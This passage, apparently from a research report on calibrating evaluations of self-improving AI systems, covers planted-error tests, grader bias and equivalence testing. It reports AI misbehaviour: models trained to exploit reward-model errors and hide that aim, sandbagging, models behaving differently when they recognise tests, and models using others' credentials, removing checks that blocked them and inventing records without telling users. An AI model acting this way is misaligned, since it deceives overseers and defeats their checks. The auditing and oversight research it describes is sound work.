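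The runs were far from independent. Across the four methods in the study, a method usually found a file's defect in all three runs or in none. Kwon therefore compared the methods file by file. The two-round method found the defect more often in seven files and less often in one. If the methods were equally good, each of the eight differences could just as easily have gone the other way. There are 2⁸ = 256 ways to assign their directions, and 28 of them give a total gap of at least nine detections, so

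*p* = 28/256 = 0.109.

The apparent advantage could easily be chance. Two of Kwon's own methods used identical prompts for their first round, yet one found 15 defects and the other 20. The competing tool also produced no output in seven of its runs, which may reflect a technical problem more than poor reviewing. Kwon calculates that a study would need about 12 to 25 files to detect a moderate difference reliably. More runs on the same eight files would not be enough.

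The same goes for a grader's error rates. If a judge marks 10 planted mistakes 10 times each, the evaluator still has only 10 mistakes from which to estimate how many others the judge would miss.

### Asking the grader whether it is sure

A grader's error rates also depend on how someone asks the question. Lavinda (2026), in *Known Good, Known Bad*, gave ChatGPT the results of a student chemistry experiment, the synthesis of adipic acid. One version had correct data, and five others each had a planted error, such as a melting point 18 degrees too low for a product described as pure. Each version had its own conversation with three requests. Lavinda first asked for a calculation and a brief evaluation, then said that a teaching assistant had found something wrong, without saying what, and finally asked for a line-by-line check for anything impossible or inconsistent.

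ChatGPT found three of the five errors after the first request and all five after the second and third. At first it missed that the volume of one ingredient was given as 2.75 litres instead of 2.75 millilitres. It accepted the amount, concluded that another ingredient had run out first, calculated a plausible yield of 51.2% and praised the product's purity. After the second request it noticed the wrong unit but kept the 51.2%, although the correct yield was about 55.5%. Anyone who uses a model in a loop to find and repair mistakes therefore needs to test both abilities.

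The extra questions brought this improvement, but they also led ChatGPT to doubt the correct version. It first accepted the data and calculated the yield correctly. When the user mentioned the teaching assistant, ChatGPT suggested that the teaching assistant might be right and raised new doubts, though it kept its calculation. After the third request, it called the data consistent but described the melting point as "almost too good". Testing only the five damaged versions would not have revealed this drawback.

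Lavinda ran each conversation once, with an unknown version of ChatGPT, and marked the answers herself, knowing which data were wrong. Five detections out of five are compatible with missing up to 45% of such errors, and a single correct case can't show how often the model doubts sound work. The second request also combined another chance to answer, a request to reconsider, and an authority's opinion, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

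Lavinda also cites a much larger study by Omar and colleagues, who added one invented detail to each of a set of physician-checked clinical case descriptions. They collected 5,400 outputs from six models under three conditions. With ordinary instructions, the models repeated or elaborated on the invented detail as fact in 50 to 82.7% of outputs, depending on the model. An instruction meant to prevent this reduced the rate but did not eliminate it. If an evaluator gives a judge such an instruction during calibration, she has to keep it for the real grading, or the measured error rates no longer apply.

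### A second grader with the same bias

Evaluators often check a loop's final result with a second grader and new tasks. New tasks remove the luck that came with selection, but not a preference that both graders share. Chen and colleagues describe this with a number, *λ*, for how much of the first grader's bias the second one has. If *λ* is 0, the second grader does not share the bias at all. If it is 1, it has the same bias in full. They prove that, on average,

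gain reported by the second grader = true gain + *λ* × rise in the first grader's bias.

The bias rises when the loop learns to produce whatever the first grader overrates, such as long or confident answers. The equation assumes that the second grader's remaining errors average out to zero. Suppose the first grader reports a gain of 12 points and the second reports 8 on new tasks. Ignoring chance, all three of these explanations fit:

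| True gain | Rise in the first grader's bias | *λ* | First grader reports | Second grader reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 points | 4 points | 0 | 12 points | 8 points |
| 4 points | 8 points | 0.5 | 12 points | 8 points |
| 0 points | 12 points | 0.67 | 12 points | 8 points |

With more tasks, the evaluator could measure the 12 and the 8 more precisely, but still couldn't tell which row is right. To find that out, the evaluator needs a reference whose errors are unrelated to the first grader's bias. Chen and colleagues suggest a program that checks the claimed property directly, a panel of experts whose agreement has been measured, or a fixed set of labelled examples.

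Sham edits can provide such examples. The evaluator rewrites sound reviews in the style that the loop has come to favour, has experts confirm that the rewrites are no better than the originals, and gives both versions to both graders. Any rise in the marks is bias. If the first grader's marks rise by 6 points and the second's by 3, *λ* is 0.5 for this preference. The graders may share other preferences that the evaluator did not think to test.

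Choosing a second grader from a different company does not guarantee a low *λ*. In the experiment mentioned earlier, a model's own judge accepted more and more of the model's outputs although accuracy stayed the same. Chen and colleagues point out that judges from other model families accepted the wrong answers too.

Using the same model as writer and judge is risky because model judges tend to favour their own output, as earlier research reviewed by Chen and colleagues found. A loop with such a judge may reject a real improvement because it looks less like the model's own writing. The evaluator can test for this by hiding human work of known higher quality among the model's outputs. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thinks that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. That is one user's opinion,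 but if it is right, error rates measured on ordinary planted work will understate the grader's errors on work that such a model has written to score well.

Human checks can have the same blind spot if they cover only disagreements. For their survey of self-improvement studies, Chen and colleagues had an AI assistant record which kinds of evidence each paper reported, and a person independently did the same for a random sample of 30 papers. The two disagreed on 177 of 900 entries. A third reader, who did not know which answer came from whom, sided with the person in 174 of those cases, so the assistant matched the final answers on 81% of entries. The third reader did not check the 723 entries on which the first two agreed. If the assistant and the person made some of the same mistakes, the assistant's true accuracy is below 81%.

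## Does success on planted tasks carry over to tasks nobody can check?

Suppose the company with the literature-review program has calibrated its evaluation on reviews with planted errors. The evaluation detects an 8-point gain in 93% of runs and raises a false alarm in 6%. The agent then works on real reviews for three weeks, and the score stays flat. The company concludes that the agent probably made no 8-point gain. Its reasoning has four steps:

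1. The evaluation detected 93% of the 8-point gains on planted tasks.
2. The evaluation works alike on planted tasks and on real reviews.
3. It would therefore have detected an 8-point gain on real reviews about 93% of the time.
4. It reported no gain, so a gain of that size is unlikely.

People rarely state the second step, and the planted runs can't establish it. To compare the evaluation's error rates on planted and real tasks, the company would need real reviews of known quality, and it used planted tasks because it had no such reviews.

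### Why a failure is stronger evidence than a pass

An evaluation that works on real reviews should nearly always pass a test on reviews with planted errors, say 95% of the time. One that doesn't may still pass half the time, because planted errors are often easier to spot. If the company starts with a 50% chance that the evaluation works on real reviews, a pass raises that chance only to 66%, and a failure lowers it to 9%.

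The flat score is weaker evidence against a real gain if the evaluation might not work on real reviews. If it were certain to work on them, the flat score would leave a 7% chance of a real 8-point gain, again starting from even odds. If there is only a 66% chance that it works on them, and otherwise it cannot detect gains, the flat score leaves a 28% chance.

Repeating the same kind of planted test adds little evidence. A grader that passed because the errors were blatant will pass again on another fifty blatant errors. Testing it on a different kind of planted error is more informative, because a grader with a particular weakness is less likely to pass both tests.

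Failure on a planted task is strong evidence only if the task is sound and no harder than the real one. The epidemiology guidance paper *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) warns that a flawed control can lead researchers to give up a study that would have produced useful results. It asks researchers who reject a design or data source because of a failed control to publish their reasons so that others can check them.

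### What has to match

Clinical researchers face the same problem when they run a trial without a placebo and have to assume that an established drug worked as it did in earlier trials. The FDA guideline on control groups allows this assumption if similarly designed trials have regularly distinguished effective treatments from less effective ones, and if the new trial was not conducted in a way that undermined that ability.

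Researchers can check the first condition in advance. The new trial should closely match the old ones in the patients it admits, the other medicines it allows and what it measures. They can fully check the second condition only after the trial, by looking at who actually enrolled and what those patients took. Old evidence can also stop applying, for example because standard treatment has changed a great deal.

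The condition is easy to meet for many infections, because far more patients recover with treatment than without it. For depression, angina or seasonal allergies, trials of effective drugs fail too often to meet it. If earlier trials more than occasionally failed to distinguish the established drug from a placebo, and nobody can explain why, then under the guideline the only interpretable result is that the new drug does better than the old one. By the same logic, if an evaluation misses its own positive control a third of the time, a flat score means little, however closely the planted tasks resemble the real ones.

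The guideline also limits how much worse the new drug may be and still count as equally good. This margin can't exceed the smallest advantage over placebo that the old drug reliably shows. Suppose a company wants to replace an expensive model with a cheap one, and the expensive model reliably beats a useless baseline by at least 5 points on this kind of task. If the company accepts any model within 6 points of the expensive one, it could accept the useless baseline.

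For AI evaluations, at least five features have to match.

| Feature | Example of a mismatch | Likely consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Task length | Two-page planted reviews, forty-page real ones | The grader finds errors in short texts and misses them in long ones |
| Output type | Planted tasks end in a number, real ones in an argument | The test never covers the grader's judgement of arguments |
| Grader | A program marks the planted tasks, a model judge the real ones | The measured error rates belong to the wrong grader |
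| Size of gain | A planted gain of 20 points, real gains of 2 | The detection rate is far too optimistic |
| Selection pressure | One planted comparison, a real loop that picks from 99 versions | The false-alarm rate is too low, and the loop has had more chances to find what the grader overrates |

Selection pressure is the hardest to match because its effects build up during the run. After three weeks of keeping whatever the grader scored highly, the loop may produce reviews that no longer resemble those the company used for calibration. The company can measure the grader's error rates again on the final version's reviews, which corresponds to the guideline's check after the trial.

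### Effects planted in real health records

Epidemiologists have a well-developed method for planting effects in real data. Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues used it in *Improving reproducibility by using high-throughput observational studies with empirical calibration* (2018), which studied the insurance records of American patients with depression. They compared the effects of 17 treatments on 22 outcomes, such as stroke and nausea, in four databases, and obtained 17,718 estimates. Each estimate is a *hazard ratio*, which compares how fast an outcome occurs in two groups. A ratio of 2 means that, at any time, patients on the first treatment have twice the risk of those on the second.

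No one assigned these patients to treatments at random. If doctors prefer one drug for older patients, that drug will seem to cause the conditions that older people tend to get. The researchers adjusted for tens of thousands of recorded characteristics, but a characteristic missing from the records could still bias the result.

To measure the remaining bias, they chose 52 outcomes that no depression treatment should cause, such as ingrown nails. The true hazard ratio for these negative controls is 1, so any consistent departure from 1 is bias. A drug that doctors give mostly to older patients may well be associated with ingrown nails, and the negative control tests whether the analysis removes that association.

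The researchers also needed effects of known size. Real side effects were unsuitable because few are known for any pair of treatments, and their exact size is uncertain. Doctors also take precautions against well-known side effects, which changes the data. So the researchers made their own positive controls by adding simulated cases to real data. If 100 patients on one drug have ingrown nails, adding about 100 simulated cases among patients on that drug gives a hazard ratio of about 2. A statistical model assigns the new cases mostly to people who already resembled those with ingrown nails, which preserves the recorded sources of bias. With target ratios of 1.5, 2 and 4, the 52 negative controls can yield up to 156 positive controls for each pair of treatments.

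The final step uses the errors on the controls to correct the real estimates. The simplest version works with the logarithm of the hazard ratio. Suppose an analysis gives a ratio of 1.30 with a 95% interval from 1.07 to 1.58, which corresponds to a standard error of 0.10 on the log scale. Suppose also that the negative controls come out 0.08 too high on average and scatter around that value with a standard deviation of 0.12 beyond what chance explains. The corrected standard error is

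√(0.10² + 0.12²) = 0.156.

Subtracting 0.08 from the log of 1.30 and using the new standard error gives a ratio of 1.20 with an interval from 0.88 to 1.63, so the apparent effect is no longer significant. Schuemie and colleagues used a fuller version, in which the average error and its spread can change with the size of the true effect, so they needed positive controls as well as negative ones.

Across 2,570 questions that all four databases could answer, the correction raised the share with little disagreement between databases from 58% to 83%. Part of this increase is automatic, because estimates with wider intervals conflict less. Comparing the results with randomised trials is a better check, and Schuemie and colleagues reproduced four of five trial findings.

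The fifth shows how the method can fail. Trials had found that bupropion causes fewer sexual problems than several other antidepressants, but in three of the databases it seemed to cause more. In one, the corrected hazard ratio for reduced libido, compared with sertraline, was 1.43, with an interval from 1.09 to 1.89, entirely above 1. The researchers suggest that doctors chose bupropion for patients whose sexual problems, or worries about them, did not appear in the records. Guidelines recommend it for patients who have had such side effects from other drugs. A control such as ingrown nails could not have revealed this bias, because hardly any doctor chooses an antidepressant on that basis.

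The positive controls have the same gap because the researchers build them from negative controls, so they contain no hidden bias that the negative controls lack. Schuemie and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that detecting some of the bias is better than ignoring all of it.

Later work has made the planting easier but less realistic. *Real-world performance of large-scale propensity score adjustment strategies* (Li, Schuemie and colleagues, 2026) compared nine ways of making groups of patients comparable, using 160 negative controls and the records of 11.4 million people with high blood pressure. Before calibration, the methods had clearly different false-alarm rates. After calibration set every rate to 5%, most methods also missed real effects about equally often. But the study made its positive controls by shifting the finished estimates for the negative controls by a known amount,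 without adding cases to the records. An analysis that halved every real effect would pass such a test, because the planted effect never goes through the analysis.

### When the controls lack the bias

Hwang, Quiroz and Gallego (2022), in *Assessing the effectiveness of empirical calibration under different bias scenarios*, tested the premise by simulating data in which they knew every true effect. Each of the 500 simulated studies had 50,000 patients and a factor, hidden from the analysis, that biased the comparison. They used five negative controls and the positive controls derived from them. The hidden factor also affected the negative controls in some simulations but not others.

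| Negative controls | 95% intervals that contained the true effect | Average width of the interval |
|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 31% | 0.10 |
| Hidden factor affects them exactly as it affects the real outcome | 79% | 0.44 |
| Hidden factor affects them to varying degrees | 91% | 0.50 |
| Hidden factor does not affect them | 36% | 0.13 |

Suitable controls helped a lot, mostly by making the intervals four or five times as wide. Unsuitable controls left the intervals almost as narrow and as wrong as before. A researcher with real data would have found the results from unsuitable controls reassuring, because controls that the hidden factor doesn't affect show little bias. Using 30 controls instead of five raised the last figure by about one percentage point.

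The simulations cover simple, linear relationships with one kind of bias at a time. Calibration lowered the share of correct intervals from 96% to 87% when the analysis had overlooked an interaction between two factors and the omission affected the controls and the real outcome identically.

Epidemiologists disagree about how closely a negative control must resemble the real question. One school wants each control to have the same sources of bias as the real question. Schuemie's school relies on a large and varied set of controls to cover the biases that matter. According to Bots and colleagues, neither assumption can be verified. They cite a review of 184 papers that used negative controls. Only 4.3% of the papers explained why the control should share the bias of the real question, and 43.5% did not specify which kind of bias the control was meant to address.

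They advise listing everything that could distort the real result, then looking for controls that the same things would distort. For the literature-review program, the list might include a confident tone, great length and citations to famous papers. If bad real reviews usually have all three, but the planted errors are in short, plain reviews, the grader's success on the planted errors is weak evidence that it can catch real ones.

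They add that negative controls are sometimes poor at detecting biases that pull a real effect towards zero, and that positive controls may do better. For example, a grader that blurs differences can pass every null test while hiding real improvements. Calibration also widens intervals, which prevents some false alarms but causes more real effects to be missed.

### Hiding known answers from a weaker overseer

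AI researchers have built planted tasks that imitate situations where nobody can check the answer. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), Ajeya Cotra proposed an experiment called *sandwiching*. The researcher picks a task on which a model knows more than a group of laypeople but less than experts. The laypeople, who can't check the model's answers, try to get good work out of it without expert help. The experts grade the results at the end, so the researcher can tell whether the laypeople succeeded.

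Bowman and colleagues ran an early version in 2022 (*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*). After chatting with an unreliable model, people answered difficult exam questions and questions about long texts under time pressure. They did substantially better than either the model alone or people without it.

Other experiments made the overseer weaker by withholding information. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues asked people questions about a story they couldn't read, while two models that could read it argued for opposite answers. The human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate.

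Debate's success on planted tasks depended partly on how the experiment handicapped the judge. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) found that debate helped a weak model judge when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. When the debaters had no extra text and were only more capable than the judge, the results were mixed. The second situation is closer to a real unverifiable task, where the overseer can read everything and still can't tell whether the answer is right. Someone who had tested debate only with hidden texts would have overestimated how well it works without them.

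*Weak-to-strong generalization* replaces the human overseer with a weaker model. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced it in a 2023 paper of that name. A weak model labels the training examples, with many mistakes, and a stronger model learns from those labels. The researchers hold the correct labels and use them only to measure the result:

gap recovered = (strong model trained on weak labels − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak model).

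If a weak model is right 60% of the time, and a strong model is right 75% of the time when trained on the weak model's labels and 80% when trained on correct ones, then training on weak labels recovers 15 of the 20 percentage points between 60% and 80%, or 75% of the gap. With GPT-4 as the strong model and a supervisor at the level of GPT-2, the best method recovered nearly 80% of the gap on standard language tasks. Ordinary training on weak labels recovered only about 10% on a task closer to the intended use, predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer.

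Burns and colleagues also gave two reasons their experiment might be easier than the real problem. The strong model had read much human text about such tasks, so it may have already known the answers, but nobody has written down the answers to problems beyond human ability. Future models may also be much better at imitating their supervisors' mistakes, since they will have read so many examples of those mistakes.

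*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026) describes how researchers at Anthropic turned this experiment into an improvement loop. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 searched for better ways to train small models, and a server that held the correct labels returned the share of the gap each method recovered. The agents recovered 97% of the gap, compared with 23% for human researchers after a week of work. The agents' best method recovered 94% of the gap on new maths problems and 47% on new coding problems. But when the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, they found no significant improvement.

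### Looking for a planted objective

An *auditing game* tests whether investigators can find a hidden flaw in a model without being told what it is. One team trains the flaw into the model, and other teams look for it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit the errors of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. They first trained it on invented documents that described 52 such errors, then rewarded it for exploiting most of them, and finally trained it not to admit its aim. The model also exploited errors that it had never been rewarded for exploiting.

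Four teams had three days to investigate. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the hidden objective. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model, and failed. This suggests that access matters, but four teams and one flawed model are too few to give a useful estimate of the detection rate. No team audited a model without a hidden objective, so the game did not measure how often auditors would wrongly report one.

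Automated auditors allow more repetitions. Anthropic reported later in 2025 that an AI agent found the objective in the same model in 13% of attempts, and that combining many agents' findings raised this to 42%.

*AuditBench* (2026) covers 56 models and 14 planted behaviours, such as excessive deference to the user or a secret political loyalty. Auditors found the behaviours more easily in models trained on documents describing them than in models trained on examples of them. Training the models further not to confess made the behaviours even harder to find. So even for the same behaviour, the detection rate depends on how the evaluator planted it, and nobody knows which method produces flaws most like those that arise by accident.

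*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a game run by the UK's AI Security Institute. One team trained some of five models to underperform under certain conditions, and another team tried to identify them but could not do so reliably. Training a model on one correct demonstration restored the hidden ability, but it sometimes also raised the scores of models that had not been trained to underperform, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been hiding anything.

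### Are planted flaws too clean?

One objection to all these games is that a planted flaw is a single, consistent behaviour, while a natural flaw may be vague, appear only in unusual situations and be mixed up with ordinary mistakes. The detection rate for planted flaws would then be higher than the rate for natural ones.

An evaluator can partly answer this by planting flaws in several ways and at several strengths, as in AuditBench, and relying on the worst result. An evaluator can also use natural flaws that someone found by other means. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, the company gives AI agents a large computing budget to provoke misbehaviour in its models. These agents have caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and inventing records to replace lost data without telling the user. OpenAI then uses these failures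 to test whether its safeguards would detect and contain them.

These cases are more natural than a trained-in flaw, but they include only those the agents found. As with two graders that share a bias, the test will make the safeguards look better than they are if the agents and the safeguards overlook the same kinds of misbehaviour.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may notice that a task is artificial and behave differently. In a study OpenAI describes, models that often reasoned about how a test would judge them respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Most people would expect the opposite, that a model behaves better when it suspects a test, so the test underestimates the danger. OpenAI's experiments suggest that a model's guess about the test's purpose helps explain the difference between tests and real use.

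The models that scored better in the tests nevertheless tended to do better in real use, so the tests helped to compare models even though they got the rate of misbehaviour wrong. This is somewhat reassuring for an improvement loop, which mainly involves picking the better version. The comparison can still go wrong if one version recognises tests more often than the other, and a loop could select for that ability without anyone intending it.

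One remedy is to make the tests more like real work. OpenAI takes stored conversations from real use, removes identifying details and has different models continue them from the same point. When a model uses a tool, another language model invents the response, based on a snapshot of the files and the original tool calls. But models can still recognize the test from inconsistencies in the invented responses, and OpenAI expects newer models to notice these more often. Evaluators therefore have to repeat the comparison between tests and real use with each new generation of models.

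Recognition is less of a problem when only the grader is under test, because the few altered reviews sit among many real ones.

### Tuning the evaluation until it passes

Suppose a team tries 20 versions of a judge's instructions on the same 50 planted errors and keeps the one that catches the most. If every version's true catch rate is 80%, and their errors are independent, the winner will catch about 90% by luck. This is the winner's curse again, now applied to the evaluation instead of the improving system. Testing the winner on a fresh set of planted errors would bring the estimate back to about 80%.

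The team may also have written instructions that suit its own style of planted error, for example by telling the judge to compare every number with its source. Testing with new errors of the same kind won't reveal this problem, because the judge will do well on new wrong numbers but no better than before on a review that misunderstands its sources. It helps if someone who has not seen the instructions plants the final set, using kinds of error that played no part in the tuning.

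If a planted error exposes a bug in the harness, the team should fix the bug. But a pass on the errors that guided the repairs is no longer an independent test. An honest report would give the result on the final set and the number of versions that came before it.

### METR's doubts about Anthropic's risk report

The premise matters most when a company uses a lack of bad findings as evidence of safety. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe and pervasive misalignment that it doesn't know about. (A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend.) The report bases this on four claims about earlier Anthropic models, deliberately adversarial training processes, how the company trained its current models, and its tests of those models.

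The argument from earlier models resembles the appeal to past trials in drug research and has the same weakness. The limitations of its argument that Anthropic lists include that capabilities and tendencies may change suddenly as models grow, which would make earlier models a poor guide, and that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed Anthropic's report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low. But the reviewers found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that its methods would have revealed a higher risk, an ability called assay sensitivity in drug trials. Some examples that Anthropic had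 left out of the public version also made them think that its monitoring of the models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly brief, and Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions.

It is consistent to doubt the methods and still accept the result. METR accepted the result mainly because it thought the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and it gave less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training. That reason will weaken as models become more capable, even if they keep passing the same tests.

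## What does a full calibration look like, and how often is it done?

Suppose a research foundation has an AI agent revise the proposals it receives and wants to know whether the revisions improve them. Nobody can check this directly, because that would require running the proposed experiments, and most of them are years away or will never happen. A team at the foundation therefore uses a model as a judge, which accepts or rejects each proposal before and after revision. The foundation, its prices and its results are invented.

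### Before the first run

The team starts with the smallest gain that would lead the foundation to pay for the agent, a rise of 15 percentage points in the share of sound proposals. About half of the proposals have a fatal flaw, one that would make the experiment uninformative. If the judge classifies both sound and flawed proposals correctly about 90% of the time, the sample-size formula gives about 240 proposals per comparison for 95% power.

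Next, the team builds a planted twin of the task. It takes 500 older proposals that experts found sound and writes a second version of each with one fatal flaw, such as a missing control group. An expert confirms that the flaw really is fatal. For each control run, a program draws 240 of the 500 and uses the flawed version of half of them as the "before" set. What happens in the "after" set depends on the kind of run:

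| Kind of run | Flawed proposals repaired | Sound proposals damaged | Share of sound proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted gain | 48 | 12 | Rises from 50% to 65% |
| Planted null | 12 | 12 | Stays at 50% |

The planted gain combines improvements with some damage, because real revisions also make some proposals worse. Every "after" proposal also gets sham edits in the agent's style, so a judge that rewards the style itself will report gains in the null runs.

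The team then freezes the judge's version and instructions, the harness, the 5% significance test and the rule for passing. A colleague outside the team prepares 40 planted gains and 60 planted nulls, shuffles them and labels them only with numbers, because someone who knew that a run contained a gain might blame a disappointing result on a glitch and repeat the run. A run that crashes counts as a wrong result.

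Nobody grades the agent's real revisions until the evaluation has passed. If the team already knew the real score, a flat one would give it a reason to keep looking for faults in the evaluation, and a high one would give it a reason to stop.

### How many control runs are enough?

The earlier calculation of an upper limit on the chance of a leak also works for control runs. If an evaluation detects the planted gain in all 20 of 20 runs, we can be 95% confident that its detection rate is above about 86%, because an evaluation with a rate of 86.1% would detect all 20 only 5% of the time. Similarly, after 20 null runs without a false alarm, the false-alarm rate could still be nearly 14%.

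| Missed gains | Runs needed to show a rate above 80% | Above 90% | Above 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 29 | 59 |
| One | 22 | 46 | 93 |
| Two | 30 | 61 | 124 |

A rule that allows no misses often rejects good evaluations. An evaluation that detects 95% of gains has only a 23% chance of detecting 29 in a row. The foundation's team therefore requires at least 37 detections in 40 runs, which shows a detection rate above 80%, and at most 4 false alarms in 60, which shows a false-alarm rate below 15%. An evaluation that detects 95% of gains and has a 5% false-alarm rate meets both conditions about 70% of the time. Raising that chance would require more runs or weaker claims about the two rates.

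These numbers assume that the runs are independent, but the team's runs all draw on the same 500 proposals, so an unusual pool would affect every run. With 500 proposals, this could add an error of at most about 2.6 points to a measured gain of about 12 points, which is tolerable. With only 30, the error could be about 10 points, and the runs would tend to succeed or fail together.

### A failure and a second attempt

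In the first test, the evaluation detects 31 of the 40 planted gains and raises 3 false alarms in 60 null runs. It fails, and chance is not a plausible explanation, because an evaluation with 95% power would miss nine or more of the 40 gains less than once in 5,000 tests.

The team first checks the answer key, then sorts the judge's verdicts by type of flaw. The judge has accepted nearly every proposal whose flaw was in the analysis plan, which comes at the end of the proposal. The harness has been cutting off the ends of long proposals, so about a quarter of the flaws never reached the judge.

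The team repairs the harness and has an outsider plant new flaws in 500 other proposals, because the old flaws guided the repair and can no longer provide an independent test. It could instead have left the harness alone and claimed only that the evaluation detects larger gains, after testing that claim on new runs.

Even with fresh tasks, repeated attempts give an evaluation more chances to pass by luck. An evaluation that detects only 80% of gains has a 2.8% chance of reaching the passing score of 37 out of 40 on one attempt, and a 13% chance of passing at least once in five. The team had decided beforehand to stop after two attempts, which keeps this chance below 6%, and it will report both attempts.

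In the second test, the evaluation detects 39 of 40 gains and raises 2 false alarms in 60 null runs. The detection rate is therefore above about 89% and the false-alarm rate below about 10%, each with 95% confidence.

### How should the team report a flat result?

The team now grades 240 real proposals before and after the agent's revisions. It mixes in 60 planted proposals, 30 sound and 30 flawed, in case the company that hosts the judge has changed the model since the test. If the judge gets eight or more wrong in either group, the team will discard the results. For each group, a judge that still errs 10% of the time would reach that limit in less than 1% of tests, while one whose error rate had risen to 30% would reach it in about 72%. The judge gets two wrong in each group.

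The judge changes its verdict on the real proposals from reject to accept 44 times and from accept to reject 38 times. The pass rate rises by 2.5 points, far short of the 6.2 needed for significance.

A good report of this result would be: "We found no gain of 15 points or more, using an evaluation that detected 39 of 40 planted gains of that size and reported a gain in 2 of 60 runs without one." Saying that the agent does not improve proposals would claim too much. Readers can use the error rates to update their own opinion. Someone who gave a 15-point gain a 50% chance beforehand should now give it about 3%, or 11% if both error rates are at the high end of their ranges. Both figures assume that the evaluation works as well on real proposals as on planted ones.

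Chen and colleagues describe a flat result from AIDE², a project on self-improving research agents. The researchers compared an agent their system had discovered with one designed by people. Each agent tried three times to improve the same starting system. The two sides ended at 0.780 and 0.782, and the researchers called the comparison inconclusive. Concluding that the agents were equally good would have required much more evidence than three runs each.

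### Showing that a difference is small

To claim that two versions are about equally good, a researcher needs an *equivalence test*. An ordinary test assumes there is no difference, and a small or noisy study will usually fail to reject that assumption. An equivalence test instead assumes the difference is at least as large as some margin, so a noisy study will usually fail to show that the versions are equivalent.

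The researcher fixes the margin before the study, then tests separately whether the new version could be better by at least that much and whether it could be worse by at least that much. Both tests have to reject those possibilities, which happens at the 5% level when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin.

For the foundation, dividing the 2.5-point rise by 0.8 to correct for the judge's errors gives an estimated gain of 3.1 points, with a 90% interval from −4.6 to 10.9. The whole interval lies within 15 points of zero, so the team can say that revised and original proposals are equivalent to within 15 points. It could not say they are equivalent to within 10 points, because the interval extends past 10.

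*Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?* includes a test of this kind. The paper compares a language model's adjustments to a prediction program with random ones, using 36 sets of published measurements of how well altered versions of a protein work. Each run started with 96 measurements, about as many as fit on one laboratory plate, and added 96 more in each of six rounds.

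The main score was a transformed rank correlation between predictions and measurements. The equivalence margin was 0.02, about the difference between correlations of 0.535 and 0.549. The language model scored 0.008 lower than the random control (95% interval −0.034 to 0.018). The difference was not significant, but the equivalence test also failed (*p* = 0.17).

The two halves of that test had different results. The published interval implies a *p*-value of about 0.02 for the hypothesis that the language model was at least 0.02 better, and 0.17 for the hypothesis that it was at least 0.02 worse. So the study gives fairly good evidence against a gain as large as the margin, but leaves open whether the language model did some harm. The first result is what matters to anyone deciding whether to pay for the language model. Establishing equivalence would have taken a larger study. If the true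 difference were zero and the variation stayed the same, about 126 sets of measurements would give an 80% chance of establishing it.

The study also has some evidence that an improvement was possible and that it could have detected one. After the main analysis, the researchers used 672 randomly chosen measurements to search for better settings for the prediction program. The settings they picked without looking at the test data beat the default by 0.072. When the measurements were picked at random, the language model's adjustments had a benefit of 0.043 (interval 0.027 to 0.059). Neither result is from a planned positive control, and the conditions differed from those of the main comparison, but the results make it unlikely that performance had already reached a ceiling or that the score was completely insensitive to improvement.

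The flat result applies only to the overall ranking. The same language model was better than random adjustments at finding the top-performing proteins, by 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1. A laboratory that wants a few good candidates might care more about finding top performers than about the overall ranking.

### How often do researchers run such controls?

The best count comes from Chen and colleagues, who searched the preprint server arXiv for papers up to 17 October 2026 whose title or abstract mentioned recursive self-improvement or a close variant, and found 173. They kept the 114 that had run an improvement loop, evaluated its result and claimed an improvement, including those whose loops had failed. In 90 of these, the researchers called their own system recursively self-improving. For each of the 114, Chen and colleagues recorded 30 features and where in the paper the evidence was.

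An AI assistant did most of the recording. In an earlier check, people examined a random sample and produced corrected entries for 29 of the 114 studies, so the table can show how much the figures depend on the assistant.

| Feature | The 90 studies | The 29 corrected by people | The other 85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested on tasks that played no part in selection | 60% | 41% | 64% |
| Ran the whole loop at least twice and tested the results independently | 22% | 14% | 25% |
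| Included a null control | 19% | 28% | 15% |
| Allowed for noise when accepting changes | 19% | 14% | 20% |

The assistant seems to have recorded held-out tasks too often and overlooked null controls. It first recorded null controls in 7% of the 29 studies, and the corrected figure was 28%. Chen and colleagues clarified their rules and had the assistant record the doubtful features again, but nobody has tested the new rules on a fresh sample. The true share of studies with null controls could be nearer a quarter than a fifth. Some of the difference between the groups may also be chance, because the sample has only 29 studies.

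The census defines null controls broadly, including accepting changes at random and running the loop without feedback, as well as shuffled feedback and useless proposals. Its list of features has no entry for positive controls, so it doesn't show how many studies checked whether their evaluation could detect a gain.

A missing null control isn't always a fault. Chen and colleagues point out that a protected final test can establish, without a null control, that a system improved. They recommend null controls when a loop scores many candidates. Repeating the loop is expensive, which probably helps explain why 73% of the 90 studies reported only one run or did not give the number of runs.

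Outsiders will often find it hard to add the missing checks later. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 systems that carry out parts of the research process. Developers had released the code for 83% of the systems, but had released the random seeds or records needed to reproduce a run for only 38%.

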